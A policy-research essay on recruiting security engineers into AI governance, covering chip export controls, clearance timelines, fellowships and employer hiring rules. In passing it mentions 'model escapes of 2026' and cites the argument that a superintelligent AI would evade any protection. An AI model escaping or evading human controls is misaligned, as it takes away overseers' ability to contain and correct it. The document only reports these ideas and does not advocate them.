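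Nvidia announced expanded export control programs on November 30, 2026, the same week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia will now require Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits, at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Reber had defended optional software that the customer controls. Customers still know about Fleet Intelligence, but it is no longer optional for these companies.

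The order of events doesn't prove that IAPS caused any of them. Chaver covers the whole history in one sentence, and she works for an AI governance funder that has reason to believe such research is influential. Nvidia was also under pressure from Congress and from smuggling cases. In March the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. Still, a think tank's idea became federal policy and then, in some form, a product. Chaver's other example is RAND's work on model weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to in their safety policies.

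The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put it and two other export control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Politico (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

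Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make advanced chips. As of December 4, Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

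If the March wording survives, the Commerce Department will have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose audits and leave the chips unchanged, and then the Clipper precedent would hardly apply. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Whoever controlled the licenses might be able to stop chips from working, so the objection to kill switches would apply in full.

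### Does doubt keep experts away?

Doubt about enforcement could sustain itself. Experts who expect bad proposals might stay out of policy, so other people would write the proposals and miss technical problems. The experts would then read the proposals and feel they were right to stay away.

There is some evidence that proposals suffer without experts. Schneier wrote that in encryption policy, almost no policymakers understood the technology and very few technologists understood the policy. He thought the two sides talked past each other and that some of the resulting proposals were "technological disasters". AI governance proposals suffer in a similar way from a lack of organizations to build what think tanks propose. Without a prototype, even a sound proposal looks speculative to an engineer.

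It is much harder to find evidence that this doubt keeps security engineers out of AI governance organizations. They may stay away because of pay or career concerns, or because they have never heard of the jobs. Enforcement proposals can also be weak because the problem is hard. Adding engineers would not by itself produce a chip that two rival countries both trust.

In the encryption dispute, experts got involved in policy because they doubted the government's idea. Abelson and colleagues, who worked at universities, Microsoft and nonprofits, wrote a detailed analysis because they thought the idea was dangerous. But they took part as critics while holding other jobs, and they told legislators to reject any proposal that lacked a concrete design and good answers to their questions. AI governance organizations also need people who will spend two years improving a design that may not work.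 An expert who doubts the design may be willing to review it occasionally but not to take that job.

No security expert seems to have said publicly that they turned down a governance job because they thought the rules were unenforceable. People who decline a job rarely publish their reasons, so such cases could be common but unrecorded. A commenter on Schneier's essay, writing as Faustus, did urge technologists to stay independent of government, arguing that they would have to sacrifice their ideals "to be invited to the table". Faustus predicted that within a year Schneier would accept some government access to encrypted information. This objection was political, so better chip designs would not resolve it.

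Accounts from experts who doubted AI rules and joined governance organizations anyway are also missing. Schneier comes closest. He opposed government access to encryption and went on to teach policy, but he was rejecting a particular kind of control, not technology policy as a whole. Chaver takes the doubts seriously and still recommends the work, though as a grantmaker. She wants people to break the problems down and find out what is feasible, and says anyone whose problem proves intractable should be able to move to a related one fairly easily. On those terms, an engineer who thinks location checks will fail could take a job testing them.

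### Doubt about the rules and doubt about the danger

An engineer who says AI rules can't be enforced may still think AI is dangerous. One argument Chaver lists against security work is that a truly superintelligent AI would evade any protection, so people should work only on alignment, which means making the AI's goals safe. Someone who believes this may worry about AI more than most think tank staff do. Making cheating slow or detectable would not reassure them, because they don't expect humans to be able to respond in time.

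Other people support enforcement without worrying about an AI catastrophe. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs all three chip measures and described them as ways to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. An engineer could work on location checks for the same reason, or because smuggling is a crime and the technical problem is interesting.

Engineers who doubt that AI rules can be enforced would be persuaded by different evidence from those who doubt that AI is dangerous. A prototype enforcement mechanism that survives a serious attack should impress the first group, but it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous. The model escapes of 2026 may have persuaded some engineers of the danger, but may also have made them less confident that any rule could contain a model.

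## What do security clearances open and close?

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. Many AI governance jobs don't require one, but some of the most technical government jobs do, and an engineer can't get a clearance just to apply. Engineers who already have a clearance could lose their access if they take a job at a think tank. Official figures show how long the clearance process takes, but the evidence on how clearances affect careers is thinner, mostly testimony and a few job notices.

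### Two jobs at CAISI

In 2026 CAISI advertised for a specialist in cyber offense, who would compare AI models' hacking skills with the methods of real attackers and brief senior officials. Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers Top Secret material and sensitive compartmented information, mostly about intelligence sources and methods. The work required "immediate access to classified intelligence", so an engineer who had spent ten years finding flaws in web browsers but had never held a clearance couldn't apply. CAISI also required a bachelor's degree with substantial coursework in computing or mathematics, which excluded self-taught hackers without a degree.

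The Agent Security job at the same center was much more open. NIST listed no clearance among the requirements and judged qualifications by experience alone. It advertised both jobs under a hiring authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so the clearance rule for the cyber offense job shrank a pool that NIST already considered too small.

Many Americans have clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal vetting, continuously monitors about 984,000 contractor employees. ClearanceJobs, a job board for cleared workers, reports that these employees make up about a quarter of the people in that monitoring program, which implies a total near 3.9 million. But many of those people presumably have only a Secret clearance, and very few can write an exploit.

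Clearances can be rare in commercial security. SentinelOne, which sells software that protects computers from attack, had more than 2,700 employees in April 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Fewer than 10 of them held clearances, as the company disclosed in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order*. That is under 0.4% of the staff. A defense contractor would have a much higher share, but an AI governance organization that recruits from ordinary security companies will mostly meet people without clearances.

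Think tanks can hire people who can't get a clearance. IAPS recruits in most countries, and most of its foreign staff could never get a US clearance. But uncleared researchers have to work from public information, and experts told RAND that most top-level state attacks never become public. An engineer with the right clearance and a reason to see the files could learn about some of those attacks, but could not describe them in a public report.

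### From sponsor to decision

To apply for a US security clearance, a person needs a federal agency, or a contractor with classified work, to sponsor them for a particular job. A contractor needs its own government approval before it can sponsor anyone. RAND does enough defense work to sponsor people, but a small nonprofit with no classified contracts usually can't.

The engineer then completes a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, debts, arrests, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. Other officials then decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions. Access to SCI requires further approval, and some intelligence agencies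 add a polygraph test.

ClearanceJobs published DCSA's latest average times for contractors' employees around September 2026.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

An engineer who started the Top Secret clearance process on the first day of a two-year job would wait about eight months, a third of the job, for the clearance.

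It is hard to tell whether the wait is getting longer, because DCSA has changed how it calculates the average. In the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the totals were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). DCSA was then averaging only the fastest 90% of cases, and it now averages all of them. If nine cases take 100 days each and one takes 900, including the slowest case raises the average from 100 days to 180.

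The government's most encouraging figure has the same weakness. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that investigations at the level that includes Top Secret fell from 157 days to 60. That figure excludes both the slowest tenth of cases and the adjudication stage, which is the longest in DCSA's new averages. Even if investigations took no time, the average contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance. The backlog of investigations also grew from 98,000 to over 152,000 in the first part of 2026.

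Older official figures are even less reliable. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that much of the data reported for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before vetting is complete, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. The estimate covers ordinary positions of trust as well as jobs with access to secrets. An early start would suit an engineer who could spend the first months on unclassified tests, but it wouldn't help with CAISI's cyber offense job, which required classified access immediately.

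### Citizenship, foreign ties and drugs

Only US citizens can hold a US clearance, with rare exceptions for limited access. Many engineers at technology companies aren't US citizens, and they can't do cleared work however long they have lived in the United States. They also can't take jobs at CAISI that don't require a clearance, because NIST hires only citizens there.

Dual citizenship and relatives abroad don't automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider which country is involved, how close the ties are and whether a foreign government could use them to pressure the applicant. This review could exclude people with knowledge that AI governance needs. An engineer who grew up in China, worked in its chip industry and still has parents there might understand better than most how a Chinese data center could evade an inspection, but would probably have a harder time getting a clearance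 than a colleague with no foreign family.

Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. For past use, officials weigh how recent and frequent it was and whether the applicant was honest about it. Recreational marijuana use can count against an applicant even in a state that allows it. Both CAISI jobs required a drug test, even the one that didn't require a clearance. Some people probably never apply because they expect to fail, and clearance statistics don't include them.

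Britain also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, but it puts more weight on how long someone has lived in the country. Its three main levels only roughly match the American ones.

| UK level | Access it usually allows | Usual UK residence | Nearest US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Sites, people or information of value to terrorists | 3 years | None |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material, with occasional supervised access to Top Secret | 5 years | Secret |
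| Developed Vetting | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material | 10 years | Top Secret, often with SCI |

The residence periods are guidelines, and some posts are open only to British citizens. An American engineer who moved to London to test models could be eligible for some of this work after a few years without becoming a British citizen, whereas a British engineer who moved to Washington would generally have to become a US citizen first.

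### Reasons for cleared engineers to stay put

Access to classified information ends when someone leaves the job that required it. Under the traditional rule, a new sponsor can usually restore the clearance within two years without a full new investigation. After a longer gap, the engineer may need one. A one-year contract at IAPS would fit within that limit. RAND's security residency lasts two or three years, so it might not fit unless the engineer did classified work there.

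Moving to another cleared job is much easier. When someone with a clearance changes jobs within the Pentagon at the same or a lower level, the new office takes about two days on average to accept the earlier vetting. A defense contractor's engineer can therefore choose between another defense job that starts almost immediately and a think tank job that might later mean an eight-month wait. However, if the monitoring program raises an alert about a person, even a move to a new contract can stop until someone resolves it, and industry representatives complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for that.

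Money is another reason to stay. *The Industry That Fights Governments for a Living Won't Fight This One* says that clearances can bring lucrative contracts and often the most interesting work, but it gives no figure for how much more cleared engineers earn. Part of any difference would probably reflect experience, since people in cleared jobs also tend to have skills that few others can learn.

Frontier labs want some of the same people. In an undated notice for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse of its models, Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance under "strong candidates may also have". The salary is $300,000 to $320,000, nearly twice the midpoint for CAISI's Agent Security job. The clearance is optional, so Anthropic can hire someone without one, which CAISI couldn't do for its cyber offense job. One notice can't show how common this preference is, but it means a cleared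 engineer who is ready to leave defense work has better-paid options than a governance organization.

Classified experience is also hard to present to a new employer. A commercial researcher can list published vulnerabilities and conference talks, but someone who found equally serious flaws for an intelligence agency may be unable to name the product or describe the attack. Employers who know the agencies can partly work around this problem. RAND, for example, lists a government training program for offensive work among its preferred qualifications, which gives it some idea of an applicant's skill without classified details. A think tank run by economists may not know what such a program involves.

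Prepublication review is the restriction that affects policy work most directly. People who receive access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) agree to submit any writing that may draw on it for government review before publication, for the rest of their lives. Some intelligence agencies impose broader rules on their former staff. A Secret clearance alone usually requires no such agreement, though its holders still may not publish classified information.

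A hardware specialist who used to break into foreign devices for an intelligence agency might now want to write about faking a chip's location. Even if the argument rests entirely on public research, the specialist may have to submit the draft for review because the subject is so close to the earlier work. Even a 30-day review would have been too slow for a memo like the one IAPS published nine days after Anthropic described Mythos. Reviewers might also remove the detail that made the argument convincing. The specialist could more easily test a prototype or comment on a colleague's draft, although secrecy rules apply to conversations too.

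These restrictions probably matter most for the small group of engineers with experience of attacks by or against states. They don't explain well why an engineer at a bank, who has no clearance to lose or secrets to protect, doesn't join a think tank.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

President Trump fired Chris Krebs, the first director of CISA, in 2020 after Krebs refused to endorse his false claim that Democrats had stolen the election. By April 2025 Krebs was SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer. On April 9 Trump issued a memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, ordering agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and investigate his time in government.

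Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review of those clearances. That wording could cover a think tank that gave Krebs a fellowship. Cleared employees could also lose access because of a colleague, whatever they had said or done themselves.

In *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025), Reuters reports that it contacted 33 of the largest US cybersecurity companies and three industry groups, and that none of the companies commented on Trump's action. (*The Industry That Fights Governments for a Living* counts 32 silent companies, but the one organization that did comment, the Cyber Threat Alliance, was an industry group.) Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Reuters that the risk of a broader response was "just too high". A security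 executive who feared retaliation would speak only anonymously.

Companies had a financial reason to be careful. Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025) explains that they can't bid for certain government contracts without clearances. SentinelOne's share price fell 7% the day after the memorandum, though the company expected no material effect on its business.

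Krebs resigned within a week, telling colleagues that this was his fight and not the company's, according to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*. Six months later he told Politico that his clearance was still revoked and that SentinelOne was still dealing with the consequences. In February 2026, ABC News's *Since Trump's return to office, here's a list of those targeted* (Charalambous, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) still listed him among the people under investigation.

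SentinelOne had grown to more than 3,000 employees by April 2026. Government sales have never been a large part of its revenue, so it could absorb the loss of a few clearances better than a defense contractor. It now warns investors that it could lose business if an executive order suspends or revokes clearances. There appears to be no public record of whether the government restored its employees' clearances.

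The administration has since revoked other people's clearances. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced 37 revocations on X. Harry Hannah, who had spent 41 years in intelligence work, learned from a friend's email that he was on the list. In *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026), he writes that he had posted nothing on social media and never received a specific allegation. He believes the purpose was to frighten people still in government into silence. A year later the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, alleging that he had told the media about Air Force One's capabilities (CBS News, *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*).

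### Public comment and policy work

The reaction to the Krebs case is fairly good evidence that companies kept quiet in public, but much weaker evidence that individual engineers did. At the RSA Conference soon afterwards, an audience of security professionals applauded Krebs loudly, and Moussouris said everybody agreed with her but "nobody is authorized to say anything officially". About 80% of the roughly 730 people who signed the open letter defending him gave a job title or an employer. Close to half were mid-career practitioners, who had less protection than the famous professors at the top of the list.

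No security engineer appears to have said publicly that they turned down an AI governance job to protect a clearance. An engineer who did this would have good reason to keep it private, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there are none.

The risk also depends on the job. A think tank researcher who publicly criticizes the administration's AI policy could endanger their own clearance and perhaps those of colleagues. An engineer who designs location checks for exported chips is working on something the White House has asked for. Government testers rarely speak publicly, though their jobs depend on the administration in other ways.

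Hannah's case suggests that staying quiet may not be enough protection, but most of the people on the published lists were former officials or prominent opponents of the president rather than working engineers. A cleared engineer could reasonably judge the danger small and still avoid it, since a defense contractor offers similar work with less publicity. An engineer without a clearance has none to lose, but an employer with government contracts may still object to what the engineer publishes.

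## Do fellowships and training programs bring security engineers in?

Fellowships and training programs probably bring in a few security engineers, but there is almost no data on how many. Some programs teach experienced security engineers about AI, some introduce them to people in the field, and some pay them while they change careers. Only TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, seems to publish a figure for what participants do afterwards, and that figure doesn't separate security engineers from other fellows. The Hewlett Foundation left better records of a much larger effort in cyber policy, a neighboring field.

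The AI programs differ greatly in the time and income an engineer must give up. Heron, which advises security professionals on AI careers, runs a research fellowship. The AI Security Bootcamp is a short course, and the AI Security Forum is a series of one-day conferences. Coefficient Giving offers career transition grants and an incubator called Navigators.

| Program | Length | Can participants keep their jobs? | Money |
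|---|---|---|---|
| Heron fellowship | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week | Yes, at the lower end of the hours | $1,000–$2,000 per project stage |
| AI Security Bootcamp (Singapore) | 7 days | Yes, with a week off | Lodging and course costs |
| AI Security Forum | 1 day | Yes | None |
| TechCongress | 12 months | No | Stipend |
| Transition grants | Varies | Depends on the plan | Based on the applicant's budget |
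| Navigators | 6 months to 2 years | Rarely | Current salary, up to a cap |

### Learning about AI

Heron's fellows need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, they work remotely in small teams with expert advisers and produce papers, open-source prototypes or technical reports. *AI Security Fellowship*, another listing for the same program, includes technical AI governance among the topics and mentions the chance to present at leading conferences. Both listings carry a note that AI generated their text, so some details may be wrong. An engineer who worries that policy work won't count in a security career may value a conference paper more than the stipend.

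The stipend is small, at most $8,000 for a project with four stages. At eight hours a week, that is about $58 an hour, close to the median for US security analysts, but at 30 hours a week it is about $15. The fellowship therefore works best for people who keep their jobs and do the research in the evenings, if their employers allow it.

On the application form for Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, candidates choose three projects in order of preference. They can also submit an alternative to the requested work sample, which should help people whose best work is classified.

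The AI Security Bootcamp has changed whom it teaches. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* advertised four weeks of security training in London in August 2025, mainly for AI safety researchers who were new to security. The next course, in Singapore in April 2026, was for 10 to 12 experienced security professionals who wanted to learn about frontier AI. 80,000 Hours made the same reversal in its career advice.

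*AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications* describes a week-long course in which participants would write a threat model for an AI system, then attack and defend it. They would then study RAND's report on model weights and the security of data centers, and spend the last day on hardware governance and treaty violations. The organizers chose a week that overlapped with Black Hat Asia and ended just before DEF CON Singapore. This was convenient for engineers already traveling to the region, but anyone attending Black Hat would have missed part of the course.

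Participants can learn what the field works on in a week, but they can't become good at it. Still, the field is so small that if a full class of 12 all moved into AI security, Chaver's count of about 120 contributors would grow by a tenth.

Security engineers who attend the bootcamp still might not move into governance. Its curriculum covers how to get jobs at AI labs as well as in government and research institutions, and labs pay far more. A course can therefore meet its own goals without bringing more security engineers into think tanks.

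Heron and the bootcamp also teach little of the policy writing that think tanks ask for. Other fellowships come closer to teaching it. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes three-month research projects in AI governance, open to both early-career people and established professionals new to the field. *Announcing the 2025 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2025) reports that New America, a Washington think tank, chose eight fellows from mid-career applicants who proposed their own research on cybersecurity or technology. An engineer could leave either program with a policy publication, which would help with an application to IAPS.

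### Meeting people in the field

The AI Security Forum lets security engineers meet people who work on AI governance. It held its August 2025 event in Las Vegas alongside DEF CON, a conference many security engineers already attend, and planned for about 200 people. The speakers included Anthropic's head of security, the director of RAND's center on AI and security, and researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. In one workshop, a RAND fellow was to explain the unsolved problems in verifying what a computing cluster is doing and discuss how participants could get involved.

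The forum's Washington event is closer to government. In 2025 it drew about 150 people from labs, Nvidia, federal departments and research institutions, and members of Congress spoke. But AI Security Forum's *Applications Open* describes the 2026 event as being for people "actively engaged in securing AI systems and infrastructure", so a hospital security engineer who is curious about AI governance but doesn't yet work on AI security would fit in better at the Las Vegas event.

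A conversation at a forum can lead to a job interview, but only if someone there is hiring, and it doesn't replace a salary.

### Replacing the lost salary

Coefficient Giving's transition grants pay for study, unpaid internships or time to explore a new career. People in any country and at any career stage can apply with a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, and the funder aims to review applications within six weeks. *Career development and transition funding* includes the example of a software engineer who takes three months to study for security certifications. The funder particularly wants people who have already thought deeply about catastrophic risks or the long-term future. A hardware specialist who had only recently heard about AI governance would find that harder to show than someone from the effective altruism movement.

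Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software engineering job at Microsoft, earned a master's degree in machine learning and joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she tests AI models by attacking them. Robi Rahman, once a chemical engineer, works on technical governance at the nonprofit MIRI. Both now do the kind of work this field needs, but Coefficient Giving doesn't mention an earlier career in security for any of the four. The funder also selected these success stories, so they don't show what usually happens.

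Navigators comes closer to removing the pay cut. Its first group will work on AI security. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* invites people from national security, frontier labs, large cloud companies and hardware companies, who are much the same people Chaver thinks the field lacks. Coefficient Giving aims to match their current salaries up to an unspecified "generous cap". If the cap is high enough, a senior engineer earning $362,500 at Anthropic might lose no base pay. But that engineer would probably still forfeit unvested shares, and nobody has promised to hold the old job open.

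Participants study a problem and prepare a proposal, ideally for a project that could grow to $10 million or more. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, $10 million would pay 13 engineers for five years, leaving aside other expenses. Navigators could therefore create jobs for security engineers as well as help a few of them change careers. Participants take a risk, though, because Coefficient Giving doesn't guarantee money for any project. If a project fails, it offers to help the participant find another role, but that is less secure than having a job.

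Another solution is for the engineer's current employer to keep paying their salary. In June 2022 the cybersecurity agency CISA announced a fellowship that would work this way. Security Magazine's *CISA launches Cyber Innovation Fellow initiative* (2022) explains that private companies would lend staff to the agency part-time for up to four months while still paying them. The first group would have no more than eight people. This arrangement removes the pay cut and the risk of having no job afterwards, but companies have to agree to it. It would also create a conflict of interest at CAISI if a lab's employee helped test that lab's models. An engineer from a bank usually wouldn't have this conflict.

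### A year in Congress

Unlike a part-time program, TechCongress requires fellows to move to Washington and work full-time in a congressional office (TechCongress, May 2026). The mid-career track requires at least eight years of experience. According to TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, fellows research policy, help write legislation, prepare hearings and explain technology to members and their staff. The early-career track doesn't require government experience, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

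A fellow learns how policy gets made and meets the people who make it. Engineers from industry usually lack this knowledge and these contacts. The fellowship doesn't come with a permanent job, although TechCongress lets mid-career fellows stay an extra month, partly to look for one. TechCongress also admits fellows only once a year. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* shows that applications for January 2027 have closed, so an engineer who decides to apply today can't start before January 2028.

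Few of the current TechCongress fellows are security engineers. *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people, and the clearest example of a security engineer is Daniel Reichert, a former cryptography architect at LinkedIn who works for Senator Ron Wyden. Several others have some cybersecurity experience, such as assessing systems for the government's auditors, but most come from data science, product management, general software or the military.

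Fellowships can place engineers very close to decisions about AI. Alexander Koch, an engineer who has worked on machine learning and embedded systems, joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January, two months before the committee approved the Chip Security Act. There is no evidence that Koch worked on the bill, but a fellow in that office could have told its drafters how someone might fake a chip's location.

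### Where participants go next

TechCongress has had more than 123 fellows since 2016, according to the job site Tech Jobs for Good. TechCongress says over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. If one in 16 has been a security engineer, as in a strict count of the 2026 class, the program has brought about eight security engineers to Congress, and about five have stayed in the public sector. Public-sector technologists work on many subjects besides AI, so probably fewer than five have reached an AI governance organization.

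TechCongress may do better in future years because it is growing. It placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025).

Heron, the bootcamp, the forum and Coefficient Giving don't appear to publish placement rates. Most of their security programs are too new for a rate to mean much. A high rate would also be hard to attribute to the programs, because someone who gives up a week's vacation to study AI security may already be planning to change jobs.

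A program could better estimate its effect by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose that 6 of 12 participants work in AI governance a year later, but so do 4 of 12 narrowly rejected applicants. The placement rate is 50%, but the program may have added only two people to the field. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so organizers would need to combine several years of results.

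### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

From 2014 to 2023 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, tried to build a field of cyber policy, which covered computer security, encryption, privacy, surveillance and internet governance. Hewlett had noticed that few experts understood both technology and policy, and that technologists and policy experts sometimes distrusted each other, problems that people in AI governance would recognize.

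The Cyber Initiative cost $163.6 million. Most of it went into 344 grants, including $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley to train people in both subjects. Hewlett also supported think tanks and journalists, and near the end of the initiative it gave $5 million to $6 million each to four institutions that mainly serve minority students.

Hewlett hired the consulting firm Informing Change to assess the results. The firm's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) drew on internal documents, earlier studies, data that another firm had collected from grantees, and interviews with foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. Interviewees agreed that the supply of trained people was much stronger than before. Enrollment in cyber programs had risen at the universities with grants, other universities had started programs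 of their own, and more graduates were entering the job market each year.

Informing Change lists "still-low demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy" among the remaining problems, and one expert wanted more emphasis on helping people get jobs. Grantees observed that technical and policy experts remained divided, despite some progress.

Much of this evidence comes from people who had received Hewlett's money or helped to spend it. They had reason to describe the initiative as a success, so their complaints are more convincing than their praise. The evaluation's executive summary doesn't say how many people graduated or what share found work in cyber policy. In *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline*, the Hewlett Foundation announced that it planned a separate study of its training grants for 2021, but the results don't seem to be public.

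It is also unclear how much of the growth Hewlett caused. Cyber policy became prominent during those ten years, and universities might have expanded their programs anyway. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the foundation says it both created interest in the field and benefited from interest it hadn't created. Anyone who evaluates an AI security fellowship after Mythos will also have difficulty separating the program's effect from growing interest in the subject.

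### Fellows, conferences and professors

The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016, posted in 2018) draws on confidential interviews with more than 30 people, about half of them grantees. Nearly all the interviewees valued fellowships that put outside experts into government. Fellows brought technical knowledge to offices that lacked it, gained the trust of people there, and kept those connections when they left. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist on an 18-month fellowship at the Federal Communications Commission, thought he was having more impact there than in his earlier work.

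Some interviewees feared that fellows would adopt the views of the office they joined. More thought that a fellowship had to last at least 18 months and that isolated fellows would change little, so government needed groups of them, year after year. TechCongress sends groups of fellows, but normally for only 12 months. Heron's fellowship lasts four months, and its fellows don't work inside a government office. Navigators can last two years, but participants prepare their own projects.

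All but a few of the people interviewed also thought it was easier to teach policy to technical people than to teach technical skills to policy people. One political insider said, "You can teach policy quicker than you can teach coding, crypto, or network architecture." This opinion supports the bootcamp's decision to recruit security professionals, though it isn't based on a comparison of the two approaches.

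Interviewees were much harsher about conferences and considered many of them a waste of time. The meetings they praised usually had no more than 30 carefully chosen people, who met repeatedly and tried to produce a practical policy proposal. By that standard, a one-day forum for 200 people is too large and too short. However, one influential interviewee said that experienced people skip the talks and build relationships at the dinners. The forum in Las Vegas set aside almost four hours for dinner and networking.

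The large university grants also drew criticism. More than half of the interviewees doubted that academics would study questions relevant to policy, engage with policymakers or work fast enough. A respected expert at one of the three universities couldn't get tenure because no department suited interdisciplinary work, and would not advise a student to follow the same path. The initiative was only two years old, which is too early to judge programs that train students. But the expert's problem came from how universities promote people, and a larger training budget would not solve it.

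### Training people when there are few jobs

Hewlett's experience is a warning against funding training without also funding jobs, but it applies only partly to AI governance. A new graduate in cyber policy who can't find a job has spent years on a degree, whereas a security engineer who takes Heron's part-time fellowship can keep their current job. Training could also help fill posts at AI policy organizations that have room for more staff, but it would do less for compute verification, where there are few employers.

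Hewlett also paid for jobs. Informing Change reports that its grants helped create cyber policy groups at think tanks, which could then hire researchers. One grantee said the money let it bring people into the field and let them learn without having to raise funds immediately. The think tanks Hewlett chose for larger and longer grants included CSET, now one of the larger employers in AI governance. Informing Change expected the university programs to last but could not tell whether the think tanks would have enough money after Hewlett left, so a funder that creates think tank jobs may have to keep paying for them.

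Programs for students can't supply mid-career engineers soon. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031 and won't have the eight years of experience that TechCongress requires of senior fellows until 2039. By then, the AI systems that governance organizations worry about will probably be very different.

CyberCorps, a US government program, pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for public service. It began with 31 students in 2001 and had produced 3,842 graduates by 2021, according to the National Science Foundation (2021). Many of them must be mid-career by now, with the government experience that Chaver says strengthens policy research. They also had jobs waiting in public agencies, which was the main thing cyber policy graduates lacked.

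Hewlett returned to the field in July 2026 by announcing the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which will give out $100 million over five years for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, according to Quantum Computing Report (2026). Eli Sugarman, who once directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading the launch. The grants will go to civil society organizations, universities, think tanks and policy research institutions, so Hewlett could again choose whether to fund training or jobs.

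If Hewlett spent a quarter of its $20 million a year on posts for security engineers in AI governance, it would pay for 20 people at a full cost of $250,000 each. That is between a third and a half of Chaver's full-time-equivalent figure for the whole field. The same $5 million would have covered a third of one university's grant in the Cyber Initiative.

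## What can employers change, and when is hiring the wrong answer?

Employers can easily remove some of the obstacles in their hiring. A think tank can decide whether applicants need a degree or a record of policy research, though it can't change federal pay limits or clearance rules. No AI governance organization appears to have published how such a change affected its applications or hires, so the case for each change rests on job notices, interviews and reasoning about who would meet the requirements.

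### Where applications stop

Around November 2024, RAND advertised for "mission-driven cybersecurity experts" in a job notice titled *AI and Information Security Researcher*. It listed reverse engineering and offensive hacking among the useful qualifications, but required every applicant to have documented experience in technical policy research, from a dissertation or a job. An engineer who had secured firmware for 12 years but never written about policy would not have met that requirement.

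RAND preferred a PhD but accepted a master's degree with five years of relevant experience or a bachelor's degree with ten. That experience had to show that the applicant could design research, carry it out and share the results. A self-taught hacker without a degree couldn't qualify, regardless of experience.

RAND was more flexible about writing samples. Applicants who had no written work, or couldn't freely share it, could send a summary of less than a page instead. This option suits people whose best work is classified. A short summary is weak evidence of how well someone writes, but RAND could assess that in an interview.

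Some of RAND's rules were looser in a notice for technical AI policy researchers, posted by about June 2025. RAND still asked for the short summary, but it invited an optional code sample and accepted personal blog posts as a sign of interest in the field. This was not a security job, so the differences may reflect the role rather than a change in RAND's practice.

| Notice | Degree | Record of policy research | Written work |
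|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, AI and information security (2024) | Bachelor's with 10 years' experience, or master's with 5; PhD preferred | Required | Sample, or summary of under a page |
| RAND, technical AI policy (2025) | Bachelor's with 5 years, master's with 3, or PhD (lowest level) | Not required | Sample, or summary of under a page; code optional |
| NIST, CAISI Agent Security (2026) | None | Not required | Four optional, unscored questions |
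| NIST, CAISI cyber offense (2026) | Bachelor's, with transcripts | Not required | Four optional, unscored questions |

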